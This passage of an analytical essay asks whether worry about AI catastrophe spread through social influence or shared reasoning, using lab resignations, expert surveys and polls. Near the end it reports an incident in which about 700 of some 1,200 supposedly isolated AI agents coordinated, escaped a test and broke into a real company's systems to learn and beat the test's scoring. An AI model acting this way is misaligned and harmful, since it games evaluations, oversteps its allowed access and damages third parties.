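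Most of Garfinkel's post is about whether Yudkowsky deserves such trust. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that needed little computing power and soon took over the world. Modern AI has instead required enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full record would look better.

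The early case for AI catastrophe relied on a sudden "takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can respond. Garfinkel reports that many people in the field no longer find the arguments for this convincing. They remained worried, which looks like copying under the refutation test, because they kept the belief after giving up an argument for it. But that argument was one Yudkowsky had made central, and devoted followers would have been slow to abandon it. Garfinkel rejected several of Yudkowsky's arguments and still thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention. We would have to check person by person whether people like him found good replacement arguments or simply kept the conclusion.

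Critics of the post replied that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that a cautious thinker has a clean record only because he predicted so little. They thought Yudkowsky's great service was to identify which questions mattered, even if his probabilities were too high. One critic also noted that effective altruists had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and thought this was strong evidence in his favour. But if they had moved because they trusted him, citing their agreement as a reason to trust him would be circular.

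Drawing on her experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer described how a movement could produce agreement without asking anyone to conform. Its organisations preferred to hire and fund "value-aligned" people because colleagues who agree work faster. Members also prized intelligence, so anyone who objected to a leader's puzzling decision risked looking too slow to understand it. Minor criticism was welcome and made a person look thoughtful, but an attack on a basic assumption suggested that the critic didn't "get it". People who felt out of place left, so the remaining members had even more in common.

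In a later essay, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, insiders who borrowed some of Cremer's proposed reforms went further. They argued that when effective altruists call someone value-aligned, they usually mean that the person accepts a whole set of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just the goal of doing as much good as possible.

Cremer's figures are about ethics. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2019, 81% favoured consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. She acknowledged that effective altruists might be right, and that selection could explain the gap as well as groupthink could. Selection seems very likely, because a movement that asks how to do the most good will appeal to consequentialists. She had little data on how much members' thinking differed, and relied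 on her impression that they read, spoke and even dressed alike.

Her most useful testimony is that other members told her they shared her worries but kept quiet in public because they feared losing respect or funding. If this was common, an outsider would have overestimated how much the movement agreed. But the silent members had not adopted the belief, so their silence is better evidence of social pressure than of contagion.

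A community can also mislead people who do check the arguments, if it controls which arguments reach them. Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and ten equally good ones that it won't. People convinced by the first set join the field, where they refine and teach those arguments, while people who prefer the second set lose interest and write about something else. Newcomers might then hear eight arguments for the danger and two against. They could weigh those ten carefully and still conclude that the case was one-sided. Their agreement would be weak evidence of how all 20 arguments compare, even though none of them had deferred to anyone. Engineers who hear about AI risk only through jokes would be in a similar position.

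The philosopher David Thorstad used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, a research centre with close links to effective altruism. He has spent years looking for the missing counterarguments. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he contends that effective altruists exaggerate several catastrophic risks and rely too much on reports and posts that weren't peer reviewed. In an academic paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he disputes the assumption that AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. He argues that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that a shortage of computing power or experimental results could slow the process. His essays mainly criticise the arguments and don't document how particular people came to believe them, but they do show that someone could work in the middle of the network and remain unconvinced.

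### Advice to think independently

Rationalists and effective altruists have long warned one another about deference. They often recommend separating two kinds of opinion. An *independent impression* is what a person would conclude from the arguments alone. An *all-things-considered view* also takes account of other people's opinions. It makes sense to act on the second but tell colleagues the first, because otherwise people count the same opinion several times.

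Suppose five people share a house. One has an independent impression that the chance of AI catastrophe is 40%, and the other four have impressions of 5%, so the average is 12%. If each of the four moves halfway towards their confident housemate before answering, they say 22.5%, and the average answer rises to 26%. A visitor would hear five worried people, though only one had found the arguments alarming. It's reasonable for the four to defer, since their housemate may know something they don't, but their answers hide their own doubts from the visitor and from one another.

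Labelling opinions in this way works only if people can tell what they would have thought without their friends. Critics of Garfinkel's post pointed out another problem, which is that people who publish their raw impressions will seem more extreme than those who quietly average in everyone else's. A community that judges people by their track records may therefore come to trust the second group more.

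Another recommendation is to build one's own model of the risk, which means working out the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely each one is. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2022 that he had found it stressful to be expected to do this. He suggested asking researchers why they hold their views and repeating the argument back to them until you can explain it yourself. This is a sensible way to learn, but it means that a person's "own" model comes largely from conversations with people in the field.

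In 2023, the physicist Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about extinction from superintelligent AI. It took him several months of reading, thinking and talking with people, according to his *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote as an imaginary interview distilled from many real conversations. Few students or members of Congress have months to spare, so most of them will have to defer to somebody, whether or not that person is worried about AI catastrophe.

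### Warnings from before the network

Several scientists worried about the control of intelligent machines decades before LessWrong. In a 1951 lecture the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human abilities. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue the goal its makers gave it too quickly for them to step in, and that the goal might turn out not to be what they wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention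 that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

These three men can't have copied the rationalists, but they weren't completely independent of one another. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that bans machines for fear that they will replace people, and Wiener illustrated his point with tales of magic wishes that go wrong. A critic could argue from these sources that the worry came from fiction, but Wiener's argument about badly specified goals makes sense to someone who has never read the tales.

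Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation of Wiener's argument in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no intentions except those its programmer gives it. Much of the dispute between Pinker and Alexander is about whether that reassurance is enough.

I. J. Good changed his mind late in life. In 1965 he had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In an autobiographical note from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Yudkowsky was a teenager at the time, and LessWrong was founded 11 years later.

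These warnings refute the claim that the network invented the concern, but they are much weaker evidence of how it reached thousands of people after 2009. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both drew on Good, and many people in the AI safety field first heard of his intelligence explosion from them. Scientists could have read the argument for several decades before that, but few took it up. A supporter of the contagion claim could say that the argument needed a community to spread, while an opponent could answer that it needed machines that seemed likely to make it come true.

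### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or further. His main reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything by exchanging the numbers that store what they know, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Hinton had spent much of his career hoping to make computer models work more like the brain, but came to suspect that the computers already had the better way of learning. He was also struck that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny.

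Hinton had met worried people at least eight years before he changed his mind, and the change came soon after a leap in what the models could do. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation between him and Bostrom at a meeting in London, a year after *Superintelligence* came out. Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He was already pessimistic about its effects, but mainly because he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with his research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". One of his former students, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI that year and later led work there on controlling superintelligent AI.

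In 2024 Hinton said that he thought the existential danger was above 50%, but that he gave a figure of 10% to 20% because people he knew thought the danger was lower. Deferring to them made the estimate he gave less alarming. By the standard of the previous example, his independent impression is more informative to an outsider.

Bengio, who leads an AI institute in Montreal, also had years of contact with people worried about AI before he became alarmed. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on making AI beneficial and attended its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. David Krueger, who was worried early, studied at his institute. In 2019 Bengio endorsed *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with the wrong goals could be disastrous. But he thought the problem was far off until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The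 following spring he signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He cut his estimate of how long AI would take to match people from decades or even centuries to between five and twenty years.

Bengio said that he had looked away from the arguments because he wanted to feel good about his work, and that he could not keep doing so when he thought about his children and young grandson. A skeptic might take this as evidence that fear overcame his judgement, but by his own account feelings had also shaped his earlier calm.

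The timing test favours shared reasoning for both Hinton and Bengio, because worried acquaintances had failed to alarm them for years and their change of mind coincided with new evidence. This doesn't rule out social influence, since ChatGPT also made it more respectable to voice such fears, and each man had reason to notice when the other spoke. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them, had known both for decades and saw the same models. He still thinks the fears are badly mistaken and that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, so neither friendship with worried scientists nor expert knowledge of the evidence was enough to convince him. LeCun spent those years at Meta, which was building AI, but Hinton had been at Google for a decade, so an employer's interests don't predict who worries either.

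Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in his endorsement of Russell's book that it had made him "a convert". He added that Russell, unlike outside alarmists, was a leading authority on AI. Pearl could follow the arguments himself, but he seems to have listened partly because of who was making them. If he had dismissed earlier versions because they came from Yudkowsky, his skepticism would also have had a social cause.

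### Jacob Coxon

Coxon is harder to classify because he had both technical knowledge and early contact with the community. A Wall Street Journal profile, also published in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, gives the order of events.

- At school: He reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which helps to shape his view of the world. In 2016 he watches DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.
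- 2020: As he graduates from Cambridge, OpenAI releases GPT-3, which he calls "the 'wow' moment".
- After Cambridge: He falls in with London rationalists who want to remake British government, and lives at Newspeak House, a shared house and event space for people interested in technology and politics.
- 2023: He joins OpenAI and works on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text.
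- 2026: He moves to Anthropic, and resigns in September.

The exposure thesis fits Coxon well, because he had read the argument as a teenager and lived among rationalists before he worked on a large model. Goertzel was right that the companies didn't introduce Coxon to the fear. But the London group was mainly interested in government, and friends in San Francisco didn't regard him as a leading figure among people worried about AI. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns.

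For years Coxon's actions also fitted poorly with the idea that he was copying others. A friend tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could endanger the world, and he refused. He saw safety researchers such as Kokotajlo leave OpenAI, but he stayed. At the time he assumed that governments would slow development if necessary. Meanwhile the models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. In 2024 a DeepMind model did well enough for a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Coxon had won a silver there himself in 2016, so he knew how hard that was.

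So Coxon may have deferred to Bostrom as a schoolboy and checked the idea against his own work ten years later. He may equally have kept a belief he picked up at school and noticed whatever seemed to confirm it. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety and switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but the switch did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". That phrase describes a mood. He told CBS News that a sufficiently advanced AI would be smart enough to kill people, which is a very general explanation, but a short television answer is a poor test of anyone's reasons. His private messages and forecasts from 2020 to 2026 would be much better evidence if he published them.

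His Olympiad team shows how hard it is to separate influence from shared traits. Three of its six members went to work for AI companies. Another of the three, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned, and also warned that humanity might not survive. The two had known each other since they were teenagers, so either could have influenced the other. But selectors had chosen them for the same rare talent, which led them both to the same industry, where they saw the same technology.

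Coxon is a stronger witness to what his colleagues believed. He said he was not a whistleblower and was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees, one of them Hubinger, then confirmed some of his statements. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Their replies make it hard to argue that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears. In October, thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* called him the tipping point of a preference cascade, in which people start to voice views they already held once others do so. But public replies alone can't show that private opinion had stayed the same.

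People who resign after Coxon don't necessarily share his fear. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left that autumn and joked that such resignations had become a cliché. thezvi reports that Robinson isn't very worried about extinction and objected to more ordinary failures in how the company handles safety. He may have followed earlier colleagues in protesting publicly, but he didn't adopt their main reason.

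Staff who stay also disagree with each other, even though they work in the same offices and can test the same unreleased systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some researchers were confident that people could always outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became. Others thought that the technology had crossed a critical threshold and that companies should stop training new models.

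### The Palisade interviews

Later that autumn, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put the chance at 10% or more, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him as calling that "ridiculously high". Kokotajlo said that a superintelligent AI would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

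The interviews are good evidence that these people are willing to put their names to such views, but they can't show how common the views are. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges this, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and so far released 12.

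Over-representing safety researchers in interviews can make a company's staff seem much more worried than they are. If a company had 100 safety researchers, 80% of them worried, and 900 other employees, 20% of them worried, then 26% of its staff would be worried overall. But if eight of 12 interviewees came from the safety team, about 60% of the interviewees would be worried, even if the interviewer chose at random within each group. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon and makes videos to change how the public thinks about AI, so it had little reason to look for calm employees.

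Some interviewees discussed their own motives. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, left because he believed AI development needed real government oversight. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, when asked whether the warnings were just marketing, told viewers they should definitely distrust her because the company pays her. Her candour is welcome, but she addressed only the influence of money. An interviewer interested in contagion would also ask who first persuaded her, which of her friends disagree, and what would make her less worried.

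### Why people misjudge their own reasons

Even an honest answer to those questions might be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

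People can also forget that they ever changed their minds. In an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973, school students gave their opinions on busing, the practice of transporting pupils to other districts to integrate schools. Later they discussed it in small groups, each with a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Many changed their views, and when the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they remembered those answers as much closer to their new views than they had been. In the same way, a researcher who came to worry about AI over several dinners in Berkeley could sincerely remember having worried all along.

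Errors of memory can also favour the contagion claim. Someone who leaves a worried community may later decide that she only believed in the danger because her friends did, although she found the arguments convincing at the time. By Cremer's account, effective altruists consider it humble to adjust their views towards those of a wiser person, so a member might credit a respected colleague with a conclusion he had mostly reached himself. Many rationalists admire independent thought, which would tempt them to claim as their own a conclusion they had taken from others. Skeptics can misremember too. An engineer who says he rejected the danger on technical grounds may have forgotten that his professors laughed at the idea.

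Statements from before and after a change of mind avoid some of these problems, because memory can't alter them. Karnofsky, whose decisions later directed hundreds of millions of dollars, left such a record. In 2012 he published a long criticism on LessWrong of Yudkowsky's institute and argued against donating to it. In 2016, as Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, he explained publicly why he had come to take the danger much more seriously. One reason was that he thought he had been too quick to assume that experts who seemed unconcerned had good reasons. If so, his earlier skepticism had rested partly on deference. In the meantime he had become close to several worried researchers, including his future brother-in-law, Dario Amodei.

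## Surveys of experts and the public

Karnofsky changed his mind after years of talking with people who worried about AI. Most people who publish machine-learning research are outside his circle, so surveys of them are a rough version of the outsider test. By now, though, many of them may have seen the arguments in the news.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning authors four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. After removing those they had invited by mistake, the researchers analysed 1,580 responses.

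The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous wave, from autumn 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which asked about an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The table's last column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

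| Wave | People invited | Replies | Median chance of the worst outcome | Even chance of machines outdoing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%) | 10% | 2042 |

The first wave, in 2016, is the most useful for judging the money thesis. Open Philanthropy had only just made AI a priority, so its grants can't have done much to shape what machine-learning authors thought, and their median answer was already 5%. However, *Superintelligence* had been out for two years, and some of them had probably read it or heard about it.

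The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them choose 10% or more. Different people also answered each wave, so some of the change could come from who replied. The change happened long before the agent incidents and resignations of 2026.

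### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 wave, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median was 10% among respondents asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% among those asked the general question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The more specific wording probably brought a particular story to mind, and people think a danger is more likely when they can picture it.

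Wording changed the forecasts of AI progress even more. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outdoing people at every task, and the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. In the 2024 wave, respondents put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every *task* at 2042, and every *occupation* at 2098. The researchers can't fully explain the gap. If one word can move a forecast by 56 years, many respondents were probably working out an answer on the spot and may not have held a firm belief that they could have caught from others.

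Asking people about extinction can also make them seem more preoccupied with it than they are. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. When AI Impacts asked about a list of scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

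Respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. If they had simply absorbed the outlook of the AI safety field, they would probably have favoured slowing down.

### Who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open such a survey, so worried researchers could be over-represented. A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) raised this problem about the previous wave, when the response rate was 15%. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer critics. She thinks people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

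The result could depend heavily on who replied. If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of all the people invited. If they were five times as likely to reply, it would correspond to about 17%. Still, about 760 published researchers gave such an answer, whatever those who ignored the invitation would have said.

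The survey may also miss worried people. According to Portfolio, it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts samples from. The 2024 figures therefore can't show what Hubinger's colleagues thought before he spoke up.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger. Before the event, their median estimate was in the 40% to 60% range. They were asked a slightly different question and chose their answers from a list of ranges, but the gap between them and the 2023 researchers is too large for these differences to explain much of it. The views of people who attend such events are therefore a very poor guide to expert opinion.

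If 10% counts as a non-negligible chance, about half of AI Impacts' respondents have AI catastrophe concern as defined here. That is too many people to belong to one social scene in Berkeley, which weakens the version of the contagion claim that depends on shared houses and parties. It does less to weaken a version in which the idea spread through books and news, because a researcher who answers "10%" may have worked through the arguments or may have picked a number that sounded responsible after seeing Hinton on television.

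In 2023, survey respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If that expectation had spread mainly from the Bay Area, we might expect those who studied in Asia to give later dates, although many people who studied in Beijing or Delhi now work in California. The finding concerns only timing, so it doesn't show how worried respondents were, since someone can expect such machines soon and look forward to them.

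### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about which AI safety ideas they knew, which objections they found convincing and how they reacted to the arguments. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The second group thought safety research was more important.

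Field found that 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the central arguments in AI safety, so at least 57% must have agreed without knowing the term. Their concern evidently didn't come from reading LessWrong thoroughly. They may have reached it through their own work or heard about it from colleagues. The statement was also mild, and many people who don't expect a catastrophe would still agree that an engineer should be concerned about one.

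Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. People worried about AI often take such results to mean that skeptics would change their minds if they understood the arguments. Critics can take them to mean that people pick up the worry in the same places they learn the vocabulary. Either process could produce these figures, and so could selection.

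An invented example shows why. Of 100 researchers, 40 know about instrumental convergence, and 30 of those 40 are worried. Of the 60 who don't, 15 are worried.

- Persuasion by argument: Everyone starts with a one-in-four chance of being worried. Forty researchers happen to come across the idea, and it convinces 20 of the 30 among them who had been calm.
- Social influence: The same 40 make friends in the AI safety field. They pick up the term at dinner along with their friends' fear, and the argument itself changes nobody's mind.
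- Selection: Nobody changes their mind at all. The 45 who are already worried look for something to read, and 30 of them find the idea. Only 10 of the 55 who are calm ever come across it.

Selection, argument and social influence all produce the same survey results. Dated records could reveal selection, as they could in campus groups, but it would still be hard to separate argument from social influence when people encountered the ideas and the friends in the same month.

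People familiar with the subject don't completely agree either. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 people in the field, all of whom took the danger at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some said that too little independent thought was one of the field's mistakes. The interviewer looked for diverse opinions, so the interviewees may disagree more than the field as a whole does. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available to defend the standard view.

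### Other expert panels

In a smaller survey, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, while others thought that nobody knows enough to estimate it. The highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, has written about the danger since at least 2016, so the arguments were well known there. The three professors' similar answers could reflect the kind of social contagion that critics describe in Berkeley, or could come from having had more time than most people to consider the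 same arguments.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another study, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own, so some social influence is part of the design. Yet the experts remained divided about what worried them most. When each chose the three risks of greatest concern for the years to 2030, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5%.

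NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the same experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless governments and companies introduce more safeguards. The study counted any harm that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so an expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Although the figure matches AI Impacts' median, it is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

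The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a panel of experts, along with experienced forecasters and members of the public, for numerical predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy. In late spring 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the panel as the best available attempt to forecast such things. The article's answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", but it describes the odds as still worryingly high.

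The panel's members also forecast nearer events, so their record could eventually show how closely experts' errors are correlated, which one-off surveys about extinction can't. The panel has found that the public expects less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

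### American opinion before and after September 2026

Polls of Americans have found widespread fear of extinction from AI for years, which is harder to explain because the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, and 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That poll came nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face and 11 months before Coxon resigned.

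Kommersant's *Politico* reports a Public First poll of 2,100 American adults, conducted on 13–15 September 2026, a few days after the resignation. thezvi quotes later figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Date | Pollster | What it asked | Answer |
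|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned people were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | YouGov | How likely AI was to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| September 2026 | Public First | How great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity | 17% almost certain to happen, 20% substantial, 26% moderate |
| Autumn 2026 | Shor | How likely it was that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" | 64% of voters very or somewhat likely |
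| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast |

These polls can't show whether more Americans believed in the danger after September 2026 than before, because that would require repeating one question word for word. The 53% in 2025 called AI's destruction of humanity likely, while the 63% in September 2026 included people who saw a moderate risk, and someone can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely. If only the people who called it almost certain or a substantial risk are comparable with the 2025 group, the figure fell from 53% to 37%. Shor's question set a lower bar again, since nearly anything *could* pose a threat.

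There is better evidence that people began to pay more attention. Shor reported that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz himself doubted that the full change in public opinion would remain after adjusting for how little most people think about the subject.

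The public also worries about AI for reasons other than extinction. In Shor's poll, 80% of voters thought AI likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, 16 points more than the share who thought it could threaten human survival. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its use in science. People who expected AI to kill everyone would probably want to stop it.

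People's habits also suggest that many hold the belief loosely. In the 2025 Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles imagines a reader who sees Hubinger's estimate in the news and asks a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one person's email makes no difference to the risk. But telling a pollster that humanity is doomed has no consequences for the respondent, so the answer is weak evidence of what they believe.

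### What might have moved opinion

The agent incidents are the best candidate for a shared cause that could have alarmed many people separately. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they said that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from the outside world exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to beat it. OpenAI revealed its role in late July, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

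Both investigators belong to the AI safety field, but the central facts don't depend on them. OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer that its agents had not attacked another company. The incident's relevance to extinction is less clear. It shows that many agents can coordinate, escape from a test and break into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to, but they were trying to do well in a test, not to harm people. To someone who already accepted instrumental convergence, this was a small example of what the theory predicts, while someone who had never heard of the theory may have seen only a spectacular computer crime.

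Public First polled Americans too late to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of what followed. By 13 September Americans had heard about the attack, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's call for slower development, and many had heard about them all at once. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), published three days after Coxon resigned, begins with the two Anthropic researchers and then explains the attack. Readers who first learned about the agents from such an article were responding to evidence, but they came across it because an insider's warning had gone viral.

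If the attack alone had moved the public, attention should have jumped in late July or August. Shor's one-week surge came in the autumn, which fits the resignation and the publicity around it better, though timing is only partial evidence. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) suggests the reason may be that the warnings gained urgency once researchers attached a date and a probability to them. A number from an insider is easy to repeat, needs no technical knowledge to understand, and can be passed on without checking.

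The same poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The narrow range counts against explanations that rely on the Bay Area's social life or on American politics. But the attack and the resignation were international news, and films about murderous machines have reached audiences abroad for decades, so shared media exposure could still explain the similar results.

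Three explanations of the events of September make different predictions about what people privately thought.

If the incidents persuaded people, anonymous estimates should have risen after July, most of all among those who understood what the agents had done. Some specialists did revise their views. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said after Coxon's post that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He had worried about AI for years, but the word "now" suggests that he thought the danger had come closer.

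If worry about AI had spread through an information cascade, in which people act on what others have done, the number of believers should have grown without much understanding of the reasons. Members of Congress may have come closest to this. Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him, had arranged to see one representative in Washington. In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Soares says that about six came in during the meeting and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" They seem to have become alarmed before they knew the basics, but they were asking for reasons, not just following others. By Mowshowitz's account, another representative, Greg Casar, had already become worried from reading the book's arguments.

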